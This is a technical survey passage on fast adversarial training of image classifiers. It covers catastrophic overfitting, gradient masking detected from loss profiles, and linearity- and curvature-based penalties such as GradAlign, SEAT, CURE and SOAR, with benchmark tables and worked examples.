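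Confidence is a similar signal. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* that raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 for the least confident quarter of each batch made training prone to collapse, while the most confident quarter tolerated the increase. The two findings probably overlap, because the cross-entropy gradient contains the factor 1 − p_y and so tends to be larger when the correct class has a low probability.

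Large perturbation budgets remain difficult. In the backdoor study's comparison at 16/255, RS-FGSM and GradAlign both collapsed in all three runs, and the methods that stayed stable ended with AutoAttack accuracies of at most about 22%. Pan's remedy changes the weights rather than the step, resetting them to their running average when validation accuracy against PGD drops. It reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with no collapse in four runs. It relies on a training method that keeps the averaged weights robust, and resetting did not fix plain FGSM training.

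### Finding gradient masking from the profile

A loss peak partway along the path is direct evidence of gradient masking. FGSM would have reached a higher loss by taking a smaller step in the same direction, so its success rate underestimates the network's vulnerability. Finding the peak takes only a few forward passes per image and doesn't require a stronger attack.

Comparing the loss at the two ends of the path is sometimes enough to show that it rises and then falls. In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, Lin, Yu and Liu observed training inputs whose loss was lower after the attack step than before it. Because the attack follows the gradient upwards, the loss must rise at first, so it peaks somewhere along the step for each of these inputs.

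The absence of a peak proves much less than its presence. During batches 140–392 of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run, FGSM perturbations of every tested size were becoming less effective while PGD defeated the network. A low, flat loss profile would have looked like robustness. Weak multi-step attacks can also mislead. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD defeated the network.

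Another warning sign is a drop in the size of a multi-step attack's perturbations. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) found this drop as an FGSM-trained network collapsed. It was visible even with a two-step attack that fooled the network on only 16% of images.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, compared several measures of masking that take little compute on 25 CIFAR-10 networks. Along the gradient direction, the loss of masked networks rose sharply near the image and then fell rapidly. In ordinary networks it rose quickly and stayed high, and in robust ones it rose much less.

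One of the measures was a linearisation error:

| predicted logit − true logit | / | true logit |

Here the logit is for the class the network assigns to the clean image, and the prediction is a linear extrapolation from that image. The table also gives the cosine similarity between FGSM and PGD perturbations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. All figures are for 8/255.

| Network | FGSM accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Linearisation error | FGSM–PGD similarity |
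|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, wide residual network | 28.0% | 0.0% | 4.03 | 0.07 |
| PGD-trained | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| FGSM-trained, stable | 33.5% | 26.0% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| FGSM-trained, collapsed | 73.0% | 0.0% | 3.37 | 0.07 |
| Feature Scatter, a published defence | 71.5% | 39.0% | 2.01 | 0.48 |

Among the 22 defended networks, the six that Gomes had identified as masked have linearisation errors of at least 2.01, and the other 16 have errors of at most 1.11. At 16/255 the gap between the groups almost disappears, as the lowest masked value is 4.22 and the highest unmasked value is 4.11.

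The three ordinary networks have errors between 3.85 and 5.35 at 8/255, as high as those of many masked defences. A large error therefore means the network is far from linear, but it is a sign of masking only when the network also appears robust to a single-step attack. Dividing by the true logit adds noise, because the ratio becomes very large when that logit is close to zero. This may be why the collapsed network's average error jumps to 148.5 at 16/255.

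Gomes considered the best measures to be the similarity between FGSM and PGD perturbations and the similarity between successive PGD perturbations. Both track the gap between FGSM and AutoAttack accuracy more closely, but they are also low for ordinary networks. The gradient norm did not distinguish the two masked defences from published papers, whose norms of about 0.02 were no higher than those of some unmasked networks.

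Measuring accuracy at only a few distances can miss a peak in the loss. Gomes's network trained with FGSM at 16/255 classified 71.0% of clean images correctly, 77.0% after an FGSM step of 8/255 and 88.5% after a step of 16/255. These figures show no failures along the line, yet AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0% at 8/255. Any peak on the FGSM line must be narrow or close to the clean image, so the sampled points should be densest near that image.

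## Defences that treat the loss as linear near the input

FGSM training fails when its linear approximation of the loss stops being accurate. Several defences add a penalty that keeps the approximation accurate while the network trains. Some measure the approximation's error across the whole ball of allowed perturbations, and others measure it only at a single training perturbation or at random points. The choice of points matters if the loss is nearly flat at the clean input and steep further out.

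### The local linearity regulariser

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define the local linearity error of a perturbation δ as

g(δ; x) = | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x) |

and take its largest value over the ball:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of g(δ; x)

On a single path, g is the gap between the loss at the adversarial input and the linear prediction from the clean input. The ball also contains every shorter perturbation tδ, so γ limits the error along the entire path:

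| φ(t) − φ(0) − t·φ′(0) | ≤ γ(ε, x) for every t from 0 to 1

Every loss profile within the budget therefore stays within γ of its tangent at the clean input. A sigmoid-like profile starts almost flat, so its total rise can exceed γ only slightly.

Qin and colleagues prove that for every δ in the ball

| ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) | ≤ | δ·∇ℓ(x) | + γ(ε, x)

The proof adds and subtracts δ·∇ℓ(x) to split the change in loss into the linear prediction and its error. By the triangle inequality, the absolute change in loss is at most the sum of the absolute values of these two terms, and the absolute error is at most γ by definition. The bound holds for any loss with a gradient at x, but computing it requires the exact maximum γ. In practice, PGD searches for this maximum and may miss it, so the computed value is a lower bound on γ.

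Both terms of the bound appear in the training objective, the local linearity regulariser:

ℓ(x) + λ·γ(ε, x) + μ·| δ*·∇ℓ(x) |

Here δ* is the perturbation with the largest linearity error, and λ and μ are fixed weights. For each batch, the trainer draws a random δ from the ball and takes a few gradient steps to increase g, clipping δ to the budget after each one. The start must be random because g and its gradient are both zero at δ = 0. This search maximises linearity error rather than loss, so δ* need not be the perturbation with the highest loss. The trainer then adds the two penalties to the clean loss and updates the model's weights.

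The motivation came from networks that Qin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with ordinary adversarial training, varying only the number of PGD steps:

| PGD steps in training | Size of γ on training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | around 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | around 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | around 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | around 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
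| 16 | around 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

An error of 10 is very large for a cross-entropy loss, since a loss of 10 means the network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.00005. The five networks form two clusters, so γ separates the collapsed networks from the working ones. But this is only weak evidence that a smaller γ makes a working network more robust.

Two-step training does not always fail. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports 48.43% accuracy for two-step PGD training against an attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think their learning-rate schedule helped by acting like early stopping. They also used the sign of the gradient, whereas Qin and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser.

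With the linearity penalty, training needs fewer search steps. When only γ was added to the clean loss, two search steps gave 44.50% robust accuracy, but one step gave 1.60%. On ImageNet at 4/255, a network trained with the full regulariser and two steps reached 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. The accuracies come from 1,000 test images.

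On CIFAR-10, the best results with the regulariser used 10 or 15 steps, so it improved robustness there but did not shorten the search. The smaller of two networks trained with the regulariser reached 51.13% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 48.79% for adversarial training. Its accuracy fell by 2.2 points between the weakest and strongest attacks, compared with 5.6 for the adversarially trained network. A smaller drop is expected if the loss is closer to linear, because a weak attack then finds nearly the worst perturbation.

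The advantage disappeared at a larger perturbation budget of 16/255 on ImageNet. The regulariser needed ten steps and gave 6.1% robust accuracy, about the same as adversarial training's 6.3%. Its clean accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training.

Qin and colleagues also argue that penalising γ should be enough without the slope term. They approximate the logits as linear and the loss as quadratic, and derive

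| δ·∇ℓ(x) | ≤ √( 2·(γ(ε, x) + e) / p_y )

where e is the size of the error in the quadratic approximation. With linear logits, the cross-entropy loss cannot be steep without also being curved, unless the correct class has a low probability. A small γ would then force a small slope. But e can be large on a path that crosses the decision boundary, as in the earlier worked example. In experiments, dropping the slope term cost 1.75 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on ImageNet.

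### Cheaper penalties

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, avoids the search. It adds to FGSM training the penalty

1 − cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) )

where η is a random perturbation drawn uniformly from the ball. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In an FGSM-trained network that collapsed, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

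A much smaller network helps explain why random points can reveal the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer and four filters until it collapsed. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised the average cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters that were responsible.

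With GradAlign, FGSM training at 8/255 reached 47.58% accuracy against 50-step PGD and 44.54% against AutoAttack. Ten-step PGD training reached 50.04% against the same PGD attack. At 16/255, accuracy against that attack was 28.88% for FGSM with GradAlign and 33.24% for ten-step PGD training. None of the five GradAlign runs at 16/255 collapsed, but Zhao and colleagues later saw collapse in all three of their GradAlign runs at that budget. The weight on the GradAlign penalty may explain the difference, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw collapses when they set it too low.

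Training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM because the penalty contains input gradients. Updating the weights therefore requires differentiating through the calculation of those gradients, which is called double backpropagation.

The loss can curve even when its gradient keeps the same direction. In a two-class model whose margin falls in a straight line from 4 to −4, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so the GradAlign penalty is zero, but the slope of the loss grows 55-fold from the clean input to the adversarial one. FGSM still finds the worst perturbation in this model because it uses only the signs of the gradient. GradAlign can therefore keep FGSM training effective without making the loss linear along the path.

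SEAT, the method of *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, penalises the linearity error g at the training perturbation itself. To find this perturbation, SEAT starts from a random point in the ball and takes one step along the sign of the gradient of a margin loss plus the linearity penalty. Because of the penalty, the step tends towards perturbations where the linear prediction fails. SEAT then updates the weights to reduce the sum of the cross-entropy at the resulting input and half the linearity error.

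| Training method | Minutes per epoch | Epochs | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 1.3 | 80 | 0.0% |
| SEAT | 1.5 | 30 | 44.3% |
| GradAlign | 3.3 | 30 | 44.1% |
| Seven-step PGD | 5.4 | 100 | 43.4% |
| Ten-step TRADES | 13.2 | 100 | 46.4% |

The paper claims that SEAT matches ten-step training in 3% of the training time. An epoch of SEAT takes 11% as long as an epoch of TRADES, and the rest of the saving comes from training for 30 epochs instead of 100. A variant that stops the training loss from falling below a set level reached 45.8% robust accuracy. Without the linearity penalty, this variant reached 42.2%, so the penalty added 3.6 percentage points and most of the robustness came from the rest of the training method.

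SEAT checks only one perturbation per image in each update, so its penalty is zero if the loss peaks partway along the path but returns to the tangent by t = 1. The random starting point makes such a peak less likely to persist across updates.

ELLE, another penalty for single-step training, avoids double backpropagation because it uses only losses, not input gradients. It estimates the loss at a point between two random perturbations by drawing a straight line between the losses at those two, then penalises the squared difference between the estimate and the actual loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the same squared error to compare their ImageNet networks.

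### How the penalties compare now

Published results for fast training methods often come from different networks and training schedules. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained them all on the same architecture for 100 epochs without extra data. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations for AutoAttack:

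| Method | Clean accuracy | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 33 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 32 min |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 47.19% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 49 min |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 52.87% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 94 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 min |

Plain FGSM does not score 0% here because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy against ten-step PGD on held-out images, and that checkpoint can come from before a collapse.

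GradAlign and N-FGSM are equally robust within the spread of the runs, but GradAlign takes nearly three times as long to train. N-FGSM has no linearity penalty and only adds strong noise before the gradient step. The most robust single-step method, NuAT, penalises inconsistent predictions around each image and reached 50.10% robust accuracy in 49 minutes. Good single-step training therefore does not need an explicit linearity penalty, at least at this budget. Pan and Yao did not test SEAT or the regulariser of Qin and colleagues.

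The large spread in ELLE's AutoAttack accuracy suggests that one run failed, since two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give the reported mean and standard deviation. By the same reasoning, the failed run would have scored about 37% against 50-step PGD, which would mean severe gradient masking. Choosing the checkpoint by its accuracy against ten-step PGD would not have caught the masking. ELLE's use of random points may also have contributed, since even an ordinary network's loss can look almost linear in random directions.

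### Why "nearly linear" and "S-shaped" can both be true

Several papers describe adversarially trained networks as nearly linear around their inputs. A sigmoid-like loss profile is far from linear, so one of these descriptions is wrong or they refer to different things.

Some of the evidence for linearity is only a comparison with ordinary networks. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* reports smaller departures from linearity after adversarial training, but in absolute units. Adversarial training also makes the late-layer features respond less to any change in the input. If every response shrank to a tenth of its size, the departure from linearity would too, even though the curve would keep the same shape.

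A second measurement in that paper is harder to explain this way. It is the largest factor by which a small input change can alter the features, measured as the input moves away from the clean image. In the ordinary network, this factor became large around the image. In the adversarially trained network, it stayed low out to roughly the perturbation budget used in training, so the features did not become much more sensitive along the path.

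Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, tested strong robust networks without comparing them with ordinary ones. They were interested in intermediate distances, the typical distance from an input to its nearest adversarial input. They divided a perturbation v into 100 equal steps and measured

‖ ∇N(x) − ∇N(x + tv) ‖ / ‖ ∇N(x) ‖

where N is the network's output. Dividing by the clean gradient means that a weaker response cannot by itself make the network look linear.

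This relative change was very small in random directions. Along the clean gradient, each step changed the network's gradient only slightly, but the changes accumulated, and their total varied widely between images. The average was about the same on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although the ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many values. In plots for individual images, the logits stayed close to their linear predictions on the way to an adversarial input.

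The exceptions were images that AutoAttack had failed to break. Their logits curved more. Melamed and colleagues conjecture that networks are less linear in directions where adversarial inputs are hard to find. If so, a linear approximation is least reliable for images on which weak and strong attacks give different results.

Their attack, MALT, also provides indirect evidence. For each wrong class, it divides the logit gap at the clean image by the norm of the difference between the two classes' gradients. If the logits were linear, this ratio would be the ℓ2 distance to the boundary with that class. MALT then attacks the nine classes with the smallest ratios. It broke every image that AutoAttack broke and a few more, and ran about five times faster on ImageNet. The clean gradients therefore predict well which classes an attack can reach, though a ranking can be right even if the distances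 are wrong.

Linear logits still allow a curved loss. The table shows how well the clean slope predicts the loss of a two-class model whose margin changes in an exactly straight line:

| Clean margin | Final margin | True rise in loss | Predicted rise | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 4.00 | 0.14 | 3.86 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.08 |

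The linear prediction is least accurate when a classifier goes from confidently right to confidently wrong. It is much more accurate when the margin starts near zero, as it often does in adversarially trained networks. The shift from confidently right to confidently wrong explains how the loss can start flat and then rise steeply even when the logits are nearly linear, but a plateau requires nonlinear logits.

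A loss can also count as "nearly linear" because it barely changes. For example, the sigmoid curve 0.3·σ(10(t − 0.5)) rises by only 0.30 and has a linearity error of 0.28 at t = 1. The slope at the clean input predicts just 7% of the rise, so the linear approximation is useless in relative terms, yet the absolute error is of the same order as the values of γ in the PGD-trained networks of Qin and colleagues.

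This explanation is limited because a loss profile that starts almost flat cannot rise by much more than γ. A sigmoid-like rise of 2 would require a γ of nearly 2, about twenty times the typical value in those networks. For a confident classification to become wrong, the loss must rise by roughly 0.6 or more. If γ averages 0.1, at most one image in six can have a γ of 0.6 or more.

The two descriptions are therefore compatible for images whose loss rises little, and for a minority whose loss rises a lot. They conflict if someone claims that a large, complete S is typical of a well-trained robust network. The measurements of γ come from training images, where attacks raise the loss less than on test images, and the PGD search may have underestimated γ. A direct test would be to measure γ and the loss profile on the same test images.

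### Linearising the logits instead of the loss

If the logits are closer to linear than the loss, a defence can approximate the logits linearly and then calculate the loss exactly. Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*. They note that the linear approximation of a ReLU network's logits is exact for small enough perturbations, whereas the loss is highly nonlinear.

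Their method, aRUB, takes each wrong class k and predicts the largest value that the gap z_k − z_y can reach within the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, the linear prediction is

z_k − z_y + ε·‖ ∇(z_k − z_y) ‖₁

Putting these values into the cross-entropy gives the training loss:

log Σ_k exp( z_k − z_y + ε·‖ ∇(z_k − z_y) ‖₁ )

The formula uses a separate worst-case perturbation for each wrong class, although a real attack must use one perturbation for all of them. It therefore never underestimates the worst-case loss when the logits are exactly linear, but it can when they are curved, because a logit gap may grow faster than its initial slope.

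The two worked examples from earlier show the difference:

| Loss at t = 1 | Straight margin | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 4.02 | 1.99 |
| Linear approximation of the loss | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Linear approximation of the logits | 4.02 | 5.70 |

Linearising the logits gives an exact result for the straight margin but greatly overestimates the sigmoid loss, because it does not account for the plateau. For a defence, overestimating the loss is safer than underestimating it, though it may make training more cautious than necessary.

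Bertsimas and colleagues compared the aRUB loss with the loss under PGD across networks trained on 46 small tabular datasets. The aRUB loss was at least as high as the PGD loss in 99% of cases at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, in 95% at 0.1 and in 81% at 0.5. For small budgets on MNIST, the aRUB loss was much closer to the adversarial loss than a linear approximation of the loss was.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. The formula needs a separate gradient for each wrong class, nine for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet, and training must differentiate through all of them. The extra computation is less noticeable on tabular data and small images.

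### Penalties when the clean slope is already small

Any defence that penalises only the gradient at the clean input is unreliable when the loss is nearly flat there and rises later along the path. The penalty is a linear estimate of how much the attack raises the loss, so in this case it is almost zero. It can even fall while the network becomes more vulnerable to attack.

Suppose the margin again falls from 4 to −4, and training doubles every logit. The margin then falls from 8 to −8:

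| | Original logits | Doubled logits |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Slope at the clean input | 0.144 | 0.005 |
| Linearity error at t = 1 | 3.86 | 7.99 |
| Loss at the adversarial input | 4.02 | 8.00 |

Doubling the logits lowers both the clean loss and the gradient penalty, so training on this image would encourage larger logits, even though the adversarial loss doubles. Misclassified training images have the opposite effect, because larger logits raise their loss.

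These defences can fail even when the gradient is not small. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* compares an iterative attack to the power method, which finds the direction a matrix stretches most by applying the matrix repeatedly. The clean gradient corresponds to a single round, which generally does not get close enough to the most damaging direction. So a network can become insensitive along its clean gradient and remain vulnerable along another direction.

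Penalizing the gradient at the clean input can still work fairly well in practice, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed with an ImageNet network, though their network fell further behind adversarial training as the perturbation budget grew. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that results depended on the budget when they added a gradient-norm penalty to FGSM training on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the penalty did almost as well as GradAlign, with 46.69% accuracy against PGD compared with 47.58%. At 16/255, it averaged 13.64% with a standard deviation of 11.2 points, while GradAlign reached a stable 28.88%.

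A penalty on γ avoids the problem with confident predictions. In the doubled-logit example, the linearity error rises from 3.86 to 7.99, so the penalty grows with the adversarial loss. The penalty also covers every direction and distance within the budget, including loss peaks partway along a path.

It does not avoid the need for a search. When the clean slope is close to zero, the linear prediction is simply the clean loss, and the linearity error becomes

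g(δ; x) ≈ | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) |

Maximising g over the ball is then almost the same as solving the inner problem of adversarial training, which is to find the perturbation that raises the loss most. On a sigmoid-like profile, the regulariser is therefore close to adversarial training with an extra clean loss, and no longer provides a shortcut based on linearity. In either method, a search that is too short can miss the steep part of the curve.

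## Defences that use curvature or several points on the path

A quadratic approximation adds curvature to the linear prediction of the loss:

φ(1) ≈ φ(0) + φ′(0) + ½·φ″(0)

If the loss is smooth, this formula becomes exact when the curvature is taken at the right point on the path instead of at the clean input. Taylor's theorem guarantees that such a point exists but doesn't locate it. On an S-shaped profile, the curvature is positive at first, zero at the inflection point (where the curve is steepest) and negative as the loss levels off. A parabola has the same curvature everywhere, so it can't bend upwards in one part and downwards in another.

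The sigmoid loss from the earlier worked examples, φ(t) = 2·σ(10(t − 0.5)), ends at 1.99. The prediction for that endpoint depends heavily on where the curvature comes from:

| Point where curvature is measured | Curvature | Predicted loss at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| t = 0.11 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| t = 0.37 | 19.2 | 9.8 |
| t = 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
| t = 0.63 | −19.2 | −9.5 |

The last prediction is impossible because cross-entropy cannot be negative. A defence that uses second derivatives therefore has to measure them at a well-chosen point or at more than one point.

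### CURE and the length of the difference step

CURE, the method of *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, penalises the change in the input gradient over a short step. It minimises

ℓ(x) + γ·‖ ∇ℓ(x + h·z) − ∇ℓ(x) ‖²

where z is the sign of the gradient scaled to ℓ2 length 1, h is the length of the step and γ is a fixed weight. Dividing the gradient difference by h would give an estimate of Hz, the Hessian multiplied by z.

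CURE checks only one direction per image because each extra direction needs another backward pass. It uses the gradient, which is a sensible choice because it tends to align with the most curved direction. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.43 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial inputs, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

The difference between the gradients at two points adds up all the curvature between those points, including the jumps at ReLU kinks that an exact Hessian omits. On an S-shaped profile, the step between the points has to be long enough to get past the flat start and reach the bend. A step over the whole path would be too long, because the slope of the sigmoid loss rises from 0.13 at the clean input to 5 at the midpoint and returns to 0.13 at the end, so the slopes at the two ends are equal. CURE might still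 detect a change in the gradient's other components.

It is unclear how far from the clean input CURE's step reached in practice. The paper gives h = 1.5 and pixel values between 0 and 255. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, a step of that size changes each by 0.027 levels, or 0.3% of the 8-level budget. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1 instead, the same h would change each by 6.9/255, most of the budget. Only the 0-to-1 scale fits the argument for a step that reaches beyond the immediate neighbourhood.

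The paper also derives how curvature affects the distance to the decision boundary. Let g be the gradient at the clean input, ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and c the rise in loss needed for a misclassification. If the quadratic approximation holds and the gradient points in the most curved direction, the distance is

(‖g‖ / ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖²) − 1 )

When ‖g‖ and c are both 1, the distance is 0.5 for ν = 4 and 0.33 for ν = 12, so more curvature brings the boundary closer. On the sigmoid loss, the formula places the two-class boundary at t = 0.92, but the loss reaches log 2 at t = 0.44. The network looks about twice as robust as it is because the curvature is measured at the start of the path, where the loss is flat.

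The experiments started from ordinary networks and fine-tuned them with CURE for 20 epochs. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 against 20-step PGD:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide residual network, CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Wide residual network, adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

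On SVHN at a larger budget of 12/255, CURE reached 28.4%, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training. The wide CIFAR-10 network kept 41.1% accuracy against 100-step PGD and 44.5% against a gradient-free attack, so there was no obvious gradient masking. The paper suggests that the remaining gap to adversarial training may come from higher-order effects or from a poor choice of h and γ. A curve that bends both ways would be an example of a higher-order effect.

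Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, tried to reproduce CURE's results with public code and with their own implementation, and failed both times.

### SOAR's second-order bound

SOAR, which Ma and colleagues proposed, uses both the gradient and the Hessian. It tries to bound the highest value that the quadratic approximation of the loss reaches within the budget. Finding that maximum exactly over an ℓ∞ ball is NP-hard, so SOAR uses an upper bound that is easy to compute.

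It starts by appending a 1 to the perturbation δ, giving a vector δ′, and by placing the Hessian and the gradient in one matrix M with an extra row and column:

δ′ᵀ·M·δ′ = δᵀ·H·δ + 2·δ·∇ℓ(x) + 1

Next it replaces the ℓ∞ ball with the ℓ2 ball that encloses it, whose radius is √d·ε for an image with d values. The squared length of δ′ is then at most dε² + 1, which limits the quadratic form to that number times the spectral norm of M. Computing this norm would require the whole Hessian, so SOAR multiplies M by a random normal vector z instead and measures the length of the result. The final expression is

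ℓ(x) + ½·(dε² + 1)·E‖Mz‖ − ½

where E denotes an average over z. A finite difference of gradients supplies the Hessian part of Mz, and one random vector per image was enough in training.

The enclosing ℓ2 ball makes the bound loose. At the end of training, PGD found an average loss of 20.15 inside it, compared with 7.0 inside the ℓ∞ ball. The proof also has a small error in the other direction, because it equates E‖Mz‖ with the Frobenius norm of M (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The average can be up to 20% smaller, so the expression is not a strict upper bound.

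Ma and colleagues recognized that an S-shaped loss profile would undermine SOAR. They credit Mądry and colleagues with showing that the loss changes logistically between a clean and a perturbed input, and point out that the Hessian at the clean input then shows very little curvature. In logistic regression, the slope and curvature are both close to zero when the classifier is confident and correct. Training can therefore reduce SOAR's penalty by making the network more confident, just as it can with a penalty on the clean gradient alone.

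Their networks did this when SOAR measured the derivatives at the clean input. The table compares three measuring points, using PGD run directly on the defended network and PGD perturbations transferred from a separate, ordinary network:

| Measuring point | Average confidence | Accuracy, direct PGD | Accuracy, transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 99.99% | 89.24% | 2.86% |
| Random point in the ball | 99.98% | 90.82% | 9.16% |
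| One-step adversarial input | 97.71% | 56.06% | 79.25% |

An attack built on another network should normally do less damage than one built on the target. The first two rows show the reverse, which is clear evidence of gradient masking. SOAR's final version therefore uses half the budget for a one-step attack and applies the second-order bound to the other half. On the sigmoid example, this would move the measurement to roughly the inflection point, where the slope is steepest and a quadratic prediction overestimates the remaining increase.

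This version looked strong against ordinary PGD but did badly against attacks with other objectives. Ma and colleagues trained small ten-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them at 8/255 with the components of AutoAttack:

| Training | Cross-entropy attack | Logit-difference attack | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 41.57% | 38.99% | 39.68% | 47.84% |
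| First-order penalty | 31.15% | 27.56% | 27.92% | 35.92% |
| SOAR | 53.40% | 18.25% | 20.22% | 35.94% |

SOAR's accuracy under the full AutoAttack can be at most 18.25%, less than half the adversarially trained network's worst result. The gradient-free Square Attack also lowered accuracy more than the cross-entropy attack did, which is another sign of masking. Ma and colleagues accept that masking may contribute but argue that it cannot explain everything, since the gradient-free attacks did not reduce accuracy to zero. At the ℓ2 budget they treat as equivalent in their derivation, SOAR's accuracy under the logit-difference attack was 0.97%.

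The first-order penalty was computed at the same kind of point as SOAR but without the Hessian, yet the network trained with it withstood the worst attack better. That network also had much lower clean accuracy (65.84% compared with 87.95%), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the second-order term, but it does show that a fuller Taylor expansion need not produce a more robust network.

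### Second-order residuals below 0.001

One measurement seems to show that a quadratic approximation is almost perfect. Gong (2023), in *Reducing Adversarial Training Cost with Gradient Approximation*, tracked

R = | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x) − ½·δᵀ·H·δ |

on CIFAR-10 during PGD adversarial training with a budget of 8/255. The residual R fell as training continued, to 0.00079 for a ResNet-18 and 0.00054 for a ResNet-50.

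The matrix H in this formula is the outer product of the gradient with itself, which Gong uses in place of the true Hessian, following the Gauss–Newton method for least-squares problems. This makes the quadratic term ½·(δ·∇ℓ(x))², half the square of the clean slope. The term contains no second derivatives of the loss, so R tests whether the clean slope alone can predict the adversarial loss.

When the slope is small, its square is even smaller. In the example where the logit margin falls in a straight line from 4 to −4, the true curvature at the clean input is 1.13, but this estimate gives 0.02. The predicted loss at the adversarial input is 0.17, and the actual loss is 4.02. For the sigmoid example, the predicted loss is 0.16 and the actual loss is 1.99. The estimator would therefore leave large residuals on both curves, so it cannot be the reason a large S went unnoticed.

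The low residuals are more likely due to the images and the stage of training. Gong measured R on training images, and a network that has fitted those images closely may have a very low loss on both the clean and the perturbed versions. If the loss rose by only 0.0008, the residual would be below 0.001 even if the rise were sigmoid-like. Testing the shape would require dividing the residual by the rise in loss.

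If R is a plain average over those training images, large S-shaped rises must have been rare among them. The loss rises by roughly 0.6 or more when an image goes from a confident correct answer to a wrong one. If the clean slope predicts almost none of that rise, an average residual of 0.00079 means that at most about one image in 750 had such a rise. However, Gong does not state how R is averaged, and 0.00079 is more than a hundred times smaller than the linearity errors that Qin and colleagues found on training images, although they searched for the worst error in the ball.

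The PGD-trained ResNet-18 classified 82.54% of clean test images correctly and 42.10% of attacked ones, so the attack changed its answer from right to wrong on at least 40% of the test set. Gong reports no residuals for test images. The measurement therefore does not rule out S-shaped curves on test images, or very small ones on training images.

The training method built on this approximation, GAAT, computes the gradient once and reuses it for ten attack steps:

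δ ← δ + α·sign( ∇ℓ(x) + H·δ )

With the Gauss–Newton estimate, the expression inside the sign function equals ∇ℓ(x)·(1 + δ·∇ℓ(x)). It has the same signs as the clean gradient unless δ·∇ℓ(x) falls below −1. If the formula is applied as written, the ten steps of 1/255 therefore amount to one FGSM step of 10/255 from a random start, followed by clipping. GAAT cut the training time of a wide residual network from 1,345 to 537 minutes and lowered its accuracy against PGD from 47.07% to 46.27%. If the second-order term barely affected the attack, training was faster because GAAT used a single gradient. Gong did not test the networks with AutoAttack.

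### SORA: using the gradient at the training input

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) use second-order information only to choose the size of the training perturbation. They began with the interior loss peaks that accompany catastrophic overfitting. A collapsed CIFAR-10 network classified 38.17% of test images correctly after an FGSM step of 3/255, 91.33% after 5/255 and 58.07% after 9/255. They call this dependence on step size "epsilon overfitting".

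In plots for CIFAR-10, PathMNIST (images of colorectal tissue) and TissueMNIST (images of kidney cells), the loss surface of collapsed networks had a bump near the clean input. Beyond the bump, the loss flattened along the FGSM direction. Ordinary networks also had distorted surfaces, but without a common shape.

To detect such distortion early, Teymourian and colleagues propose a measure called PertAlign:

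cos( ∇ℓ(x + η), ∇ℓ(x + η + δ) )

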